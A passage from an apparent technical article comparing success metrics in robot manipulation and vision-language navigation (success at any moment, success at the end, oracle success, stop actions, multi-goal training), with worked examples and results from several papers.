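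The choice of score can reverse a ranking. If a second policy reaches the goal in 80 runs and finishes there in 78, it scores 10 points lower than the first policy on success once but 8 points higher on success at end.

Different behavior after arrival can produce the same gap. Twenty robots may have dropped the object for good, or all 90 may have kept nudging it in and out of the target, with the object inside 78 percent of the time. The gap also depends on when the episode stops. If the object has a 1 percent chance of slipping away on each step after arrival and never comes back, 82 percent of arrivals are still at the goal after 20 steps and 37 percent after 100, while the rate of success once is the same in both cases.

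### Why ManiSkill doesn't reset on success

ManiSkill can run many copies of an environment in parallel and reset each one as soon as its robot succeeds. Its documentation recommends turning off these early resets for evaluation, so that every copy runs until the time limit whether the robot succeeds or fails. It says only that this is necessary for fair evaluation, but running every copy to the time limit avoids at least two problems.

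If episodes reset on success, measuring success at any moment and at the end gives the same score, because every successful run ends on the step where it succeeds. The policy in the example would score 90 percent on both.

The other problem is that ManiSkill's sample code records only completed episodes, which can overrepresent quick successes relative to slow failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 steps from half of its starting positions and fails after the full 100 steps from the other half. Its true success rate is 50 percent. Suppose also that many copies run for 100 steps, each starting a new episode after a success. A copy that begins in a hard position completes one failure. A copy that begins in an easy position completes one or more successes, and any failure that follows is still unfinished when the test stops. The average copy completes about one success and half a failure,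 so the measured success rate is about two-thirds.

Without resets, each copy completes exactly one episode and the measured rate is 50 percent. ManiSkill's *Baselines* says all the results it links to follow this setup. The rule applies to testing, so a trainer can still reset on success during training.

### Resetting on success during training

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, compared the two arrangements in training. Their software trains vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on language models and guided by camera images and written instructions. When training with PPO, the software offers two ways of running the simulated robots:

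- **Fixed Episode Length:** every environment runs until the maximum episode length, and then all of them reset together.
- **Partial Reset:** each environment resets as soon as its robot succeeds or runs out of time, whatever the others are doing.

In the PPO experiments on ManiSkill, 128 environments each ran for 160 steps per round of training, with a limit of 80 steps per episode. Fixed-length episodes give 256 attempts per round. If the robot needed 40 steps to succeed, half of each episode would come after success, and partial resets would double the number of attempts to 512 with the same amount of simulation.

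Zang and colleagues found that partial resets consistently led to a higher success rate for the same number of training steps in both models they tested, OpenVLA and a variant called OpenVLA-OFT. They show the result as training curves and don't give the size of the difference in the text. The objective was to succeed at least once per run, so the steps after a success could not improve the score.

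A lower discount factor also shortened runs on average. With partial resets, shorter runs mean more attempts, so the two settings reinforce each other in favouring speed.

OpenVLA-OFT outputs several actions at a time, 8 in the ManiSkill experiments and 25 in another simulator, RoboTwin, which complicates when an episode ends. If the robot succeeds partway through a batch, the software can either reset immediately or finish the batch first. If it finishes a batch of 25, the robot could take up to 24 more steps after succeeding.

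### Removing the actions after success

Zang and colleagues handled success differently when they trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm runs a group of attempts from the same starting state and gives each one a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (total reward of the attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Every attempt runs to full length, but the trainer can remove all steps after a success from the training loss. Zang and colleagues call this the valid action mask.

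In a group of eight attempts, a robot might put a carrot on a plate four times, then knock it off in two of those four. If the reward is 1 for succeeding at any moment, the group's rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so all four successful attempts have an advantage of +1. The mask limits reinforcement to the actions up to the success, whereas without it training would also reinforce the actions that knocked the carrot off.

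If the reward depended on success at end, only two of the eight attempts would earn it. Their advantage would be about +1.73, while the other six, including the two that lost the carrot, would get about −0.58. Training would then make knocking the carrot off less likely, but only if the loss still included the steps after the first success. The mask removes those steps, so it suits a reward for success once but would defeat the purpose of a reward for success at end.

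That alternative reward has a drawback too. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole attempt, so it would also discourage the good approach made by the two robots that lost the carrot. To correct for this, the training data would need enough attempts in which the carrot stayed on the plate.

Zang and colleagues found that the mask consistently improved performance on LIBERO-Goal, a set of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Performance improved further when they divided each attempt's loss by the number of steps left after masking, which prevents long attempts from dominating the training. Neither change brought a clear benefit on ManiSkill.

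The paper describes the effect as dependent on the task. Episode length may be part of the reason, since its LIBERO episodes lasted up to 512 steps and its ManiSkill episodes only 80. A robot that finishes a LIBERO task in 150 steps has 362 left, or 71 percent of the episode.

The table lists how training handled success in the main experiments, with the success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

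| Simulator | Model and algorithm | Step limit | After a success in training | Success once before | Success once after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA, PPO | 80 | Reset | 53.9% | 96.1% |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA, GRPO | 80 | Masked | 53.9% | 84.4% |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA-OFT, PPO | 80 | Reset | 28.1% | 97.7% |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA-OFT, GRPO | 80 | Masked | 28.1% | 94.1% |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT, GRPO | 512 | Masked | 42.1% | 98.1% |
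| RoboTwin | OpenVLA-OFT, GRPO | 100 to 400 | Masked | about 21% | 84.6% |

PPO with resets beat GRPO with the mask on ManiSkill, but the algorithms differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that resetting is better than masking.

Zang and colleagues don't report success at the end of an episode for any of these policies, so their results can't show whether the robots maintain success after reaching it. A robot that puts a carrot on a plate and knocks it off while pulling back its arm gets the same score as one that leaves it there. The comparison between resets and full episodes also uses the score that resets are meant to improve.

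The resets may not have made the robots worse at holding. Vasan and colleagues' simulated arm stayed on its target longer after training in episodes that ended there, although those episodes ended only once the arm had almost stopped. Running the policies from both training modes to full length and comparing their success at end would settle the question for vision-language-action models. ManiSkill's recommended evaluation already records success at end.

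Zang and colleagues also tested two policies on closing a real drawer. One was trained only on demonstrations, and the other was trained further with reinforcement learning in simulation. Each succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, though the second pushed more directly. A closed drawer normally stays closed, so measuring success at the end would probably also have shown little difference between the two policies.

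### When any success is enough

The RLinf documentation page *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark* recommends success once for monitoring training. One argument for this is sample efficiency. If the task is over as soon as the robot succeeds, simulating what it does next takes computing time that could go into new attempts.

If a supervisor stops a robot arm as soon as the cup is on the shelf, it doesn't matter that the policy would have knocked the cup off ten seconds later. A user study in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) counts a trial as successful if the robot completes the task before a timeout, and records the time until completion. Checking for success only at the end would not be enough to measure that time, because it depends on when the task was first complete.

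In other tasks the robot is supposed to leave the goal state after reaching it. In the chained household tasks of ManiSkill-HAB, for example, the robot finishes one subtask and then starts the next. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which tests robots on long household tasks, marks each subgoal as completed the first time its condition holds, then moves on to the next.

Success at end can also be a harsh test for a policy trained on demonstrations. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation* sets the step limit for each group of tasks at or above the length of the longest demonstration, so a robot that finishes sooner has to keep acting until the limit. If the demonstrations stop when the task is done, the policy has never seen what to do afterward. It may bump into the object it has just placed, which matters only if nobody will stop the robot when it finishes.

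### What a brief success can hide

Counting success at any moment gives the robot more chances the longer it runs. A flailing arm with a 0.2 percent chance per step of satisfying the goal by accident would succeed at some moment in 38 percent of 240-step episodes and 62 percent of 480-step episodes. RLinf's example settings for LIBERO-Spatial, another group of LIBERO tasks, use these two limits for different models. The limits vary partly because the models issue actions at different rates, but two success-once scores are hard to compare unless the robots had similar opportunities to succeed.

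Success once can also count an object that slides through its target because of residual velocity. The argument from supervision assumes that the supervisor would notice such a brief success while it lasts. A simulator can check the exact position of every object after every step, but on a real robot a person or a model has to judge from what is visible. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this from video. The model compares recent images with earlier ones, explains what has changed, and estimates the robot's progress on a scale from −100 to 100. This estimate serves as the reward for training.

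In a speed test, SOLE-R1 took about 1 second to judge each frame, while GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, accessed over the internet, took about 9 and 8 seconds. If a robot lifted a can for two seconds and dropped it, either of the slower models would still be judging the first frame when the can hit the table.

Automated judges can also report a success that never happened. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand and found that a hallucinated success was the main cause of 42 percent of failures with GPT-5 as the judge, compared with 9 percent with SOLE-R1. A supervisor that made this mistake could stop the robot before it had finished. Some navigation tests avoid an outside judge by requiring the agent to declare that it has arrived.

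### What current papers count

Schroeder and colleagues count a run as successful if the success condition holds at any timestep, explicitly including transient successes such as briefly lifting an object. They describe the rule as consistent with earlier work on robots that learn manipulation by trial and error. Under this rule, policies trained with SOLE-R1 as their only source of reward succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 tasks.

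How much the rule matters depends on the task. In the real-robot experiments, one task was to touch a strawberry on a cluttered table, which requires only a moment's contact. Picking up a can counted as a success if the robot visibly lifted it off the table at any point, although someone who asks for this probably wants the robot to keep holding the can. When the task was to push a can towards a cube, the can had to end up within 1 centimetre of the cube, which sounds more like a test of its final position.

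SOLE-R1's reward is stricter than this test. At every step, the robot receives a reward based on its estimated progress. The model's training videos include reversed sections in which an object moves away from its goal, and the model learns to lower its estimate in those sections. A robot that drops the can should therefore lose reward for the rest of the episode. The reward thus encourages the robot to hold the can, but the success rate doesn't measure whether it does. A chart comparing the model's estimates with true success has the same limitation, because it averages the highest value from each run.

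LIBERO's instructions describe a reward of +1 when the task is finished, and its environment returns a reward and a "done" flag after every step. This suggests that it checks the scene at each step, without waiting to see whether the result lasts. RLinf usually scores LIBERO by running about 500 trajectories for each of four standard groups of tasks and reporting the share with at least one success, even in settings where the episode continues after a success. Zang and colleagues' 98.1 percent on LIBERO is a score of this kind.

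Other benchmarks end the run when the robot reaches the goal, so they can't show whether the result would have lasted. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), which tests robots on tks that combine reasoning with physical action, execution ends when the task is complete. BEHAVIOR's *predicate goal* check likewise ends the episode when all the goal conditions are met. *ManipScope* (2026) records success when its conditions are satisfied during execution. Those conditions are demanding about which object the robot moves and in what order, but as worded they don't require the result to last until the end.

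In training, the reward can be ambiguous in the same way. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to any run that completes the task, such as opening a drawer. PyTorch's *SuccessReward* gives 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and its documentation describes this as the reward used in this kind of robot training. The code reads a success flag at each step. If the flag describes the current scene, the episode must continue after success for this reward to favour holding the goal.

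A trainer can also define success so that the robot has to maintain the result. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) does this for several real-robot tasks. A robot that picks up a spatula has to keep a stable hold after lifting it. A mug pulled into a square has to remain there after all motion stops, and a mug turned upright has to stay upright after release. With criteria like these, it matters much less whether the score counts success at any moment or only at the end, because a momentary touch never counts.

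*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers for treating a score from one fixed evaluation setup as evidence of general manipulation ability. That setup includes when the test checks for success. A 98 percent success rate alone doesn't show whether the robots put objects where they belong and left them there or only got them there briefly.

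### How large the gap might be

Papers that publish both scores for the same policies are hard to find. Neither Zang and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues do so. ManiSkill's evaluation setup records both scores from the same runs, so the logged results it links to should allow the comparison, but the page doesn't list the figures.

The closest evidence comes from Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, whose cube-pushing arm reached its goal in about 90 percent of runs but spent almost no time there. They recorded time at the goal instead of success at the end. Few of those runs can have ended with the cube on the target, unless it happened to arrive just before the time limit. This suggests a gap of close to 90 points between success at any moment and success at the end. The case is extreme because the training objective rewarded only a fast arrival, so it can't serve as an estimate for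 other robots.

The gap between success at any moment and success at the end is probably small when the object stays where the robot puts it, as with a closed drawer or a block on a table. It could be much larger when the robot has to keep acting, as when it holds a can in the air. An average over many tasks would combine both kinds of task, so a benchmark made up mostly of drawer and door tasks might show little difference even if its robots were poor at holding things.

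Both scores come from the same episodes, so measuring the gap requires no extra runs. The gap is the share of runs that reached the goal but didn't finish there. For a true gap of 20 points and n independent runs, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.2 × 0.8/n), which is 4 points for 100 runs and about 13 for 10. Schroeder and colleagues typically tested each policy on 20 episodes in simulation and 10 on the real robot. Ten runs would reveal a gap like the cube-pushing arm's but could easily miss one of 20 points.

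## Navigation agents that must declare arrival

In Room-to-Room, a widely used navigation test, an agent follows written directions through a building and must decide for itself when it has arrived. It succeeds only if it issues a stop action close to the target. If it walks through the target area and stops somewhere else, it fails. By contrast, when a robot lifts a can and then drops it, the simulator detects the brief success, so the robot doesn't have to.

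### The Room-to-Room task

In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) built the task from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels and offices. The agent moves between the points where the photographs were taken, which are about 2.25 metres apart. Crowd workers wrote 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words each, for routes that average 10 metres. One route goes up a staircase and past a bathroom to a spot beside a bed.

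The episode ends when the agent chooses to stop. The run succeeds if the shortest path from there to the goal is less than 3 metres, which allows an error of about one viewpoint. Every route is at least 5 metres long, so stopping immediately never succeeds.

Anderson and colleagues also report oracle success, which scores each run as if the agent had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. Ordinary success and oracle success resemble success at end and success once, respectively, except that the agent chooses when to end the run. The gap between them is again the share of runs that reached the goal but ended elsewhere.

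The agent has no momentum and nothing to balance, so it could stay at any goal it reaches, as at B in the A/B world. The difficulty is recognising the goal, because the agent receives a description of it instead of its coordinates and has never seen the test building.

### Reasons for requiring a stop action

Some earlier navigation tests ended the episode automatically once the agent was close enough to the goal. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group on evaluation advised against this because it doesn't distinguish an agent that recognises its goal from one that stumbles on it. The group recommended that the agent signal arrival with a special action, "DONE", and that its position be evaluated at that moment, "not at some favorable preceding time during the episode". A run without the signal fails even if the agent came close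 to the goal.

The Room-to-Room paper adds a practical reason. An agent that can tell when it has arrived is free to start another task there.

The stop action tests whether the agent recognizes the goal, but only because the agent can use it just once. If the agent could declare arrival at every viewpoint without penalty, it would succeed whenever its path crossed the goal region, and its success rate would equal its oracle success rate.

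The rule can change a result considerably. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 episodes, using a workflow that checked the model's requests to stop. It reports success in 26 episodes, or 52 percent. In 18 of these, the workflow accepted a stop near the goal. In the other eight, the agent ran out of actions when it happened to be close enough. One run ended 0.68 metres from the goal, although the agent's last decision was to keep moving forward. Under the working group's rule, only the 18 accepted stops would count, and the success rate would be 36 percent.

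### Has the gap narrowed?

Two of the original baselines learned by imitating shortest paths. With teacher forcing, the agent follows the correct route throughout training. With student forcing, it follows its own choices and learns the best next action from each place it reaches. A third baseline turns in a random direction and takes five steps forward.

*Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) presents SRDF, which trains on about 20 million machine-written instructions that a navigation agent filters by how well it can follow them. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) presents NavGRPO, which further trains an existing agent, ScaleVLN, with a form of GRPO that uses eight attempts per instruction.

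The table gives results on the same set of unseen buildings. The results for DUET, a 2022 system, are those listed in the SRDF paper. The last column is the gap divided by oracle success.

| Agent | Oracle success | Success | Gap in points | Share of runs reaching the goal that ended elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (2017) | 22.0% | 16.3% | 5.7 | 26% |
| Teacher forcing (2017) | 29.1% | 19.6% | 9.5 | 33% |
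| Student forcing (2017) | 28.4% | 21.8% | 6.6 | 23% |
| DUET (2022) | 81% | 72% | 9 | 11% |
| SRDF (2024) | 90% | 86% | 4 | 4% |
| ScaleVLN, before NavGRPO training | 87.5% | 79.4% | 8.1 | 9% |
| NavGRPO (2026) | 89.2% | 81.9% | 7.3 | 8% |

The gap has narrowed a great deal as a share of the runs that reached the goal. The student-forcing agent from 2017 lost 23 percent of those runs, while the two recent systems lost 4 and 8 percent. The gap has not steadily declined in percentage points, and NavGRPO's is slightly larger than student forcing's, but an agent that rarely reaches the goal can only have a small gap by that measure.

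People don't always stop in the right place either. On a separate test set, they had an oracle success rate of 90.2 percent and a success rate of 86.4 percent. SRDF scored 89 and 85 percent on that set, so the gap between its two rates is about the same as theirs.

The SRDF paper says that better training data gives the agent stronger clues about when to stop. Its results support this for the first round of new instructions, which reduced the gap between oracle success and success from 6.9 to 4.7 points. Two more rounds raised both scores but widened the gap to 5.2 points before the final training.

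Many recent systems use R2R-CE, a version of the task in which the agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) lists how often about 20 systems reached the goal and how often they succeeded in R2R-CE's unseen buildings. NaVid, an early system based on a language model, reached the goal in 49.1 percent of episodes and succeeded in 37.4 percent, so it failed in 24 percent of the episodes in which it reached the goal. The latest version of Efficient-VLN reached the goal in 78.2 percent and succeeded in 73.2 percent, so it failed in only 6 percent of the episodes in which it reached the goal. *GlanceNav* (2026) lists the same scores for Efficient-VLN.

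Like success once, oracle success favours longer runs, and an agent that toured the whole building would score 100 percent. In a test of 100 episodes, *C²Nav* (2026) reached the goal in 41 and succeeded in 31. With one component removed, it reached the goal in 43 but succeeded in only 26. Someone using only oracle success might have left the component out, although a difference of two episodes could easily be chance.

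### How the stop action changes the learning problem

With a stop action, the agent has to decide whether to end the episode or continue. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and 0 for stopping elsewhere. Stopping is a true termination, so its expected value is p, the probability that the agent is in the goal region. Continuing is worth γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. The agent should stop when

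p ≥ γV(s′)

Stopping in the wrong place can be a sensible guess. If the agent is 60 percent sure that it has arrived but continuing is worth 0.75, it should keep looking. If it is lost and continuing is worth only 0.2, it should stop even if it is 30 percent sure. Just before the time limit, it should stop if it has any chance of being right.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) labels some of its agents' stops as gambles, based on the agents' own closing assessments. In one such gamble, the agent took a closed door to be the bathroom mentioned in its instructions and stopped as close to it as it could, 3.72 metres from the goal.

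The reward can also depend on distance. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained a Room-to-Room agent with a reward for each action equal to the reduction in its distance from the target. Without discounting, these rewards add up to

starting distance − final distance

Suppose an agent starts 10 metres away, walks through the goal and stops 4 metres beyond it. It earns a reward of 6, while an agent that stops at the goal earns 10. Unlike a first-arrival reward, this reward penalizes overshooting. But stopping 2.9 metres from the goal earns barely more than stopping 3.1 metres away, although only the first counts as a success. Wang and colleagues mention an additional reward for success, which would distinguish the two.

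During a test, the agent can't learn its location from either reward, so it still has to judge from the images and instructions whether it has arrived. Demonstrations provide little practice at this. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that each demonstration contains many movements but only one stop, at the end.

The task is to find any example of a named object, such as a towel, in an unfamiliar home. The demonstrating expert explores the same way whatever the object is, so an agent that imitates it can also search for new kinds of object. But to stop correctly, the agent has to recognise the object, and it has only seen the expert stop at the kinds used in training.

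### Overshooting and stopping early

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) interprets a large gap between oracle success and success as a sign that the agent has difficulty learning when to stop. A small gap doesn't show that the agent has learned when to stop, because an agent that stops before reaching the goal fails under both scores.

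Karim and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their own agent, AlphaNav. They trained it three times from different random starting points and tested each version on 1,839 episodes. The average results were:

| Outcome | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Stopped within 3 metres of the goal | 53.3% |
| Came within 3 metres but failed | 8.9% |
| Stopped without ever coming within 3 metres | 34.0% |
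| Never came within 3 metres and never stopped | 3.8% |

The third group mixes agents that stopped too soon on a good route with agents that were going the wrong way. To see how much the stop decision mattered, Karim and colleagues replaced it in one of the three trained agents with a perfect one, which ended the run once the agent was within 1.5 metres of the goal. The success rate rose from 53.6 to 72.5 percent.

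Correcting overshoots accounts for less than half of this gain. When the agent decided for itself when to stop, it came within 3 metres of the goal in 62.2 percent of episodes, so correcting every overshoot would have added at most 8.6 points. At least 10.3 points must come from episodes in which the agent stopped too early and would have reached the goal if it had kept going.

Errors in choosing the route reduce success even more. When Karim and colleagues gave the agent perfect directions but left it to decide when to stop, it succeeded in 84.6 percent of episodes. With perfect stopping as well, it succeeded in 99.7 percent.

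Early stops are common partly because the agent has many chances to stop too soon. The breakdown of AlphaNav's decisions implies that it made about 126,000 of them more than 3 metres from the goal and stopped on about 2,300 of those, or 1.9 percent. If an agent needs 20 decisions to reach the goal and has a 1.9 percent chance of stopping wrongly on each, it will stop early in about 31 percent of runs. A missed stop is easier to correct because AlphaNav usually moves no more than a metre per decision, so it often gets another chance to stop before it leaves the goal region.

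Overshoots vary in size. One agent in *Embodied Agents Take Control* passed within 3 metres of its goal, crossed a hall to the next doorway and stopped 3.62 metres from the goal. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reported a fire extinguisher beside a doorway and stopped 12.3 metres from the goal, although its path had entered the goal region. It succeeded at the same task in two other runs. Such cases were rare in that study, with one to three per run, while the model issued a stop in 96 to 99 episodes per run.

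### Training the stop decision

AlphaNav has a separate output for stopping, which estimates the probability that the agent is within 2 metres of the goal. During training, every state within that distance counts as a stopping example, so a route can provide several instead of one. Stopping examples are still much rarer than continuing examples, so Karim and colleagues give each one 4.64 times the weight. They correct for this weighting during tests, and the agent stops when the corrected probability exceeds 0.9.

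Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces success from 53.3 to 48.5 percent because the agent stops earlier. Even choosing the best threshold for each building after seeing the results would raise success only to 54.2 percent.

Karim and colleagues also tried training that concentrated on the stop decisions that were hardest for the agent. This cut the calibration error of the estimated probabilities by about half, but the success rate was 53.2 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for the agent trained in the usual way. Both agents stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in about a third of episodes.

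Liu and colleagues had more success by training a separate model to recognise the goal. They first examined an agent trained only to imitate actions, which came within 0.25 metres of the named object in 76 percent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 percent. Before each action, they then gave it a correct list of the objects in view and the distance to the goal. Success rose to 89 percent, and the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but still failed fell from 24 to 5 percent.

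The agent also reached the goal more often with this information, in 94 percent of episodes. It no longer stopped in the wrong place, so some of the improvement probably came from episodes that it would otherwise have ended early.

No one can supply correct labels in an unfamiliar home, so Liu and colleagues trained a perception model to predict them from camera images. A second model reads these predictions along with the images and chooses the action. They tested the design on kinds of object that had not served as goals in training:

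| Design | Success |
|---|---|
| Agent that receives no description | 63.6% |
| One model that writes the description and then acts | 50.7% |
| Separate model that reports only the distance to the goal | 60.1% |
| Separate model that reports only the objects in view | 68.7% |
| Separate model that reports both | 69.6% |
| Correct description supplied | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from recognising what is in view. The agent did worse with a description that gave only the distance than with no description. It did worse still when one model did both jobs, so the result depends on what the description contains and on training perception separately.

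Liu and colleagues' full system also stopped more reliably than LightNav-0, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. It succeeded in 90 percent of the episodes in which it came within 0.25 metres of the goal, compared with 80 percent for LightNav-0. In one episode, where the goal was a flower vase, LightNav-0 came within 0.25 metres of the vase on step 40, then turned away and stopped 7.4 metres from it on step 280. Liu and colleagues' system reached the vase on step 59 and stopped on the next step.

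These figures come from a corrected version of the test. The official version can reject a valid stop when the scene's labels use another word for the object, such as "sofa" for a couch. Liu and colleagues merged such names and removed the 23 percent of episodes that had wrong labels. The expert that produced the demonstrations succeeded in 72 percent of episodes under the official rules and 96 percent under the corrected ones. Some of the stopping errors recorded under the official rules may therefore be labeling errors.

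## Sequences of goals, where leaving is correct

A Room-to-Room agent completes its task by stopping at the goal, but stopping there is a mistake if that goal is only the first of several. A robot that must go through a doorway, cross a hall and reach a desk should be in the doorway only briefly. Rewarding it for every time step in the doorway would teach it to stay there.

How the robot goes through the doorway still matters. Suppose it is a car that always moves forward and turns slowly. If position alone defines the goal region, the car satisfies the goal at any heading. But if it comes through facing the wrong way, it may hit a wall before it can turn towards the desk.

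In the A/B world, it mattered whether the agent could stay in its entry state. For an intermediate goal, it matters whether the agent can get from that state to the next goal. A car crossing the doorway at the right angle can continue even though it can't stay there. Being able to stay doesn't help a robot wedged firmly in the doorway, because it will never reach the desk.

### How an ending hides a bad arrival

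Many systems for long tasks use a planner to list intermediate goals and a single goal-conditioned policy to pursue them one at a time. Serris and colleagues point out that the policy usually treats each goal as if it were the only one.

Suppose the car can take a straight line to the doorway and arrive on step 10, but at an angle that makes a crash unavoidable. It can also swing wide, arrive on step 12 and reach the desk on step 22. With a discount of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching each goal, the returns are:

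| Training scheme | Straight approach | Wide approach |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends at the doorway | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The episode continues to the desk | 0.63 | 0.91 |

If the episode ends at the doorway, the target for the arrival step is 1 whatever the car's heading, so the later crash can't lower the value of the straight approach. The learner also trains with the desk as a goal, so it may have a correct estimate of 0 for reaching the desk from that position. But the target for reaching the doorway doesn't include that estimate, because the episode ends there.

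When the agent reaches the doorway, the trainer has to reward the arrival once, switch to the next goal and let the episode continue. If the episode continues but the doorway remains the goal and keeps giving rewards, the agent will try to stay there.

### Training on two goals at once

Serris and colleagues do this by giving the policy two goals, the current one and the one that follows it. When the agent reaches the current goal, it receives a reward of 1 and the following goal becomes the current one. Only the second goal can end the episode, and whether it does depends on the task. The target for the arrival step is therefore

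y = 1 + γV(s′, next goal)

The last term is 0 if the car can no longer reach the next goal. Bootstrapping gave the agent in Infinite Cube Pusher a similar reason to prepare for its next target.

The method also uses hindsight replay. For 80 percent of the training samples, the program replaces the two goals with two places that the agent reached later in the same run, in the order the agent reached them. It then recalculates the reward, the goal switch and the ending. A run that missed both original goals can still provide an example of going through one place on the way to another.

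A second version of the method gives the policy both the current goal and the final goal of the whole route. The agent receives a reward for every goal along the way, so in principle it can prepare for all of them. But after each substitution, the program has to query the planner for the goal that would come next, which can be slow.

### What happened in three environments

Serris and colleagues compared these two versions with an agent that received only the current goal and another that received only the final goal. All four used hindsight replay and the same learning algorithm, TD3, and each was trained ten times from different random starting points. The environments had different rules for endings:

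- **Dubins Hallway:** A car moves through a maze at constant speed and can only steer. If it hits a wall, it is stuck. Training episodes end at the goal.
- **Goal-Conditioned Cartpole:** A cart has to reach a position while balancing a pole, then stay there. Reaching the goal doesn't end the episode.
- **PointMaze Serp3:** A ball rolls through a winding maze, pushed by forces that the agent controls. Episodes end at the goal. Serris and colleagues removed the usual speed limit.

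| Goals the policy receives | Hallway | Cartpole | Ball maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final only | Slightly over half of the test goals | Usually succeeds | Fails to reach distant goals |
| Current only | 20% | Usually succeeds, but takes longer | Succeeds, but bounces off walls |
| Current and following | All | Usually succeeds | Fastest and most stable |
| Current and final | All | Usually succeeds | Learns more slowly and succeeds less often |

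The hallway test used five goals, so 20 percent equals one goal. In one run, the current-goal agent's estimated value rose towards 1 as a goal came within reach. The agent then reached its second goal too late to turn for the next one, and the estimate dropped to 0. The two-goal agent's estimate was often above 1, which is possible only if the estimate includes more than one reward.

In the cartpole task, the current-goal agent made the opposite mistake and slowed down before each goal. Its training rewarded every step at the goal, so it learned to slow down in case it had to stop there. During the test, this was unnecessary because the planner replaced each intermediate goal as soon as the cart arrived. The two-goal agents received only one reward at an intermediate goal and went straight through.

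The same kind of agent was therefore careless about how it arrived when training episodes ended at the goal and too cautious when they continued, so neither setting suits an intermediate goal.

Seeing the final goal didn't help the agents, though it should help an agent plan further ahead. In the hallway, the value estimates of the agent that saw the final goal reflected only the next two or three goals. Serris and colleagues suggest that rewards were slow to affect estimates over such long routes and that the policy had to handle a much wider range of goal pairs.

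If the second goal ends the episode, training does not penalize the two-goal agent for a bad arrival there. In use, the planner supplies a new following goal each time the agent reaches one, so the agent may have time to correct its approach. Serris and colleagues warn that looking two goals ahead may not be enough in more complex environments. They tested only small environments, with a planner that followed handmade maps.

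### Household tasks made of many subtasks

In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained a simulated mobile robot on three household tasks. In TidyHouse, it moves five objects to new places. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of a fridge and puts one in. In SetTable, it takes a bowl from a drawer and an apple from a fridge, puts both on a table, and closes the drawer and the fridge.

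Shukla and colleagues use separate policies to pick up objects, place them, and open and close doors and drawers. They count a subtask as successful if the robot achieves it at least once within 200 steps. In a whole task, the system moves to the next subtask the first time the current one succeeds, and the robot can complete a subtask only if all the earlier ones succeeded.

If the subtasks were independent, the success rate for a whole task would be the product of the subtask success rates. The table shows this product, using average rates in the training apartments for policies specialised for each object. SetTable also has four subtasks involving doors and drawers, with success rates of 83 to 89 percent.

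| Task | Picking | Placing | Number of subtasks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 81.75% | 65.77% | 10 | 4.5% |
| PrepareGroceries | 66.57% | 60.22% | 6 | 6.4% |
| SetTable | 80.85% | 73.31% | 8 | 19.2% |

Shukla and colleagues plot the measured completion rates but do not give the values. They report that the rates for TidyHouse and SetTable fell somewhat short of the product, and that the rate for PrepareGroceries dropped sharply when the robot picked up its second object from the fridge. In an easier version, they removed the collision limits and let the robot place an object anywhere on the correct surface. Completion rates rose, but none exceeded 20 percent.

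They suggest two reasons for the shortfall in TidyHouse and SetTable. A subtask may leave the robot or the object in a state that the next policy handles badly, or the robot may disturb objects it has already placed. For PrepareGroceries, they conclude that taking the first object out of the fridge disturbed the others too much.

The paper uses the product of the subtasks' average success rates as an optimistic bound, but the actual success rate can exceed it. Suppose two subtasks each succeed every time in the same half of the apartments and 60 percent of the time in the rest. Each averages 80 percent, so the product is 64 percent, but the robot would complete both in 68 percent of runs. Such variation between apartments could hide some of the damage from poor handoffs.

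Even so, failures within the subtasks matter more than handoffs here. The product of the subtask success rates is 4.5 percent, so the robot would fail TidyHouse about 95 percent of the time even if every handoff worked as well as a fresh start. To complete ten independent subtasks half the time, it would need a success rate of about 93 percent on each.

The experiment also makes some handoffs easier than they would be in a real home. Between subtasks, the robot teleports instead of driving. Its new position is drawn from the same range as in training, and its arm is arranged as it was in training. The placing policy is trained with grips that the picking policy produced. However, the robot can't reset the clutter it leaves behind.

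In one apartment layout that the robot hadn't trained in, the fridge door opens against a wall, where the arm can't reach the handle. The robot opened the fridge in 88 percent of runs but never managed to close it. A policy that prepared for the next subtask might open the door less far, although it would still have to open it to at least 75 percent of its range to succeed.

### Runs that succeeded and then failed

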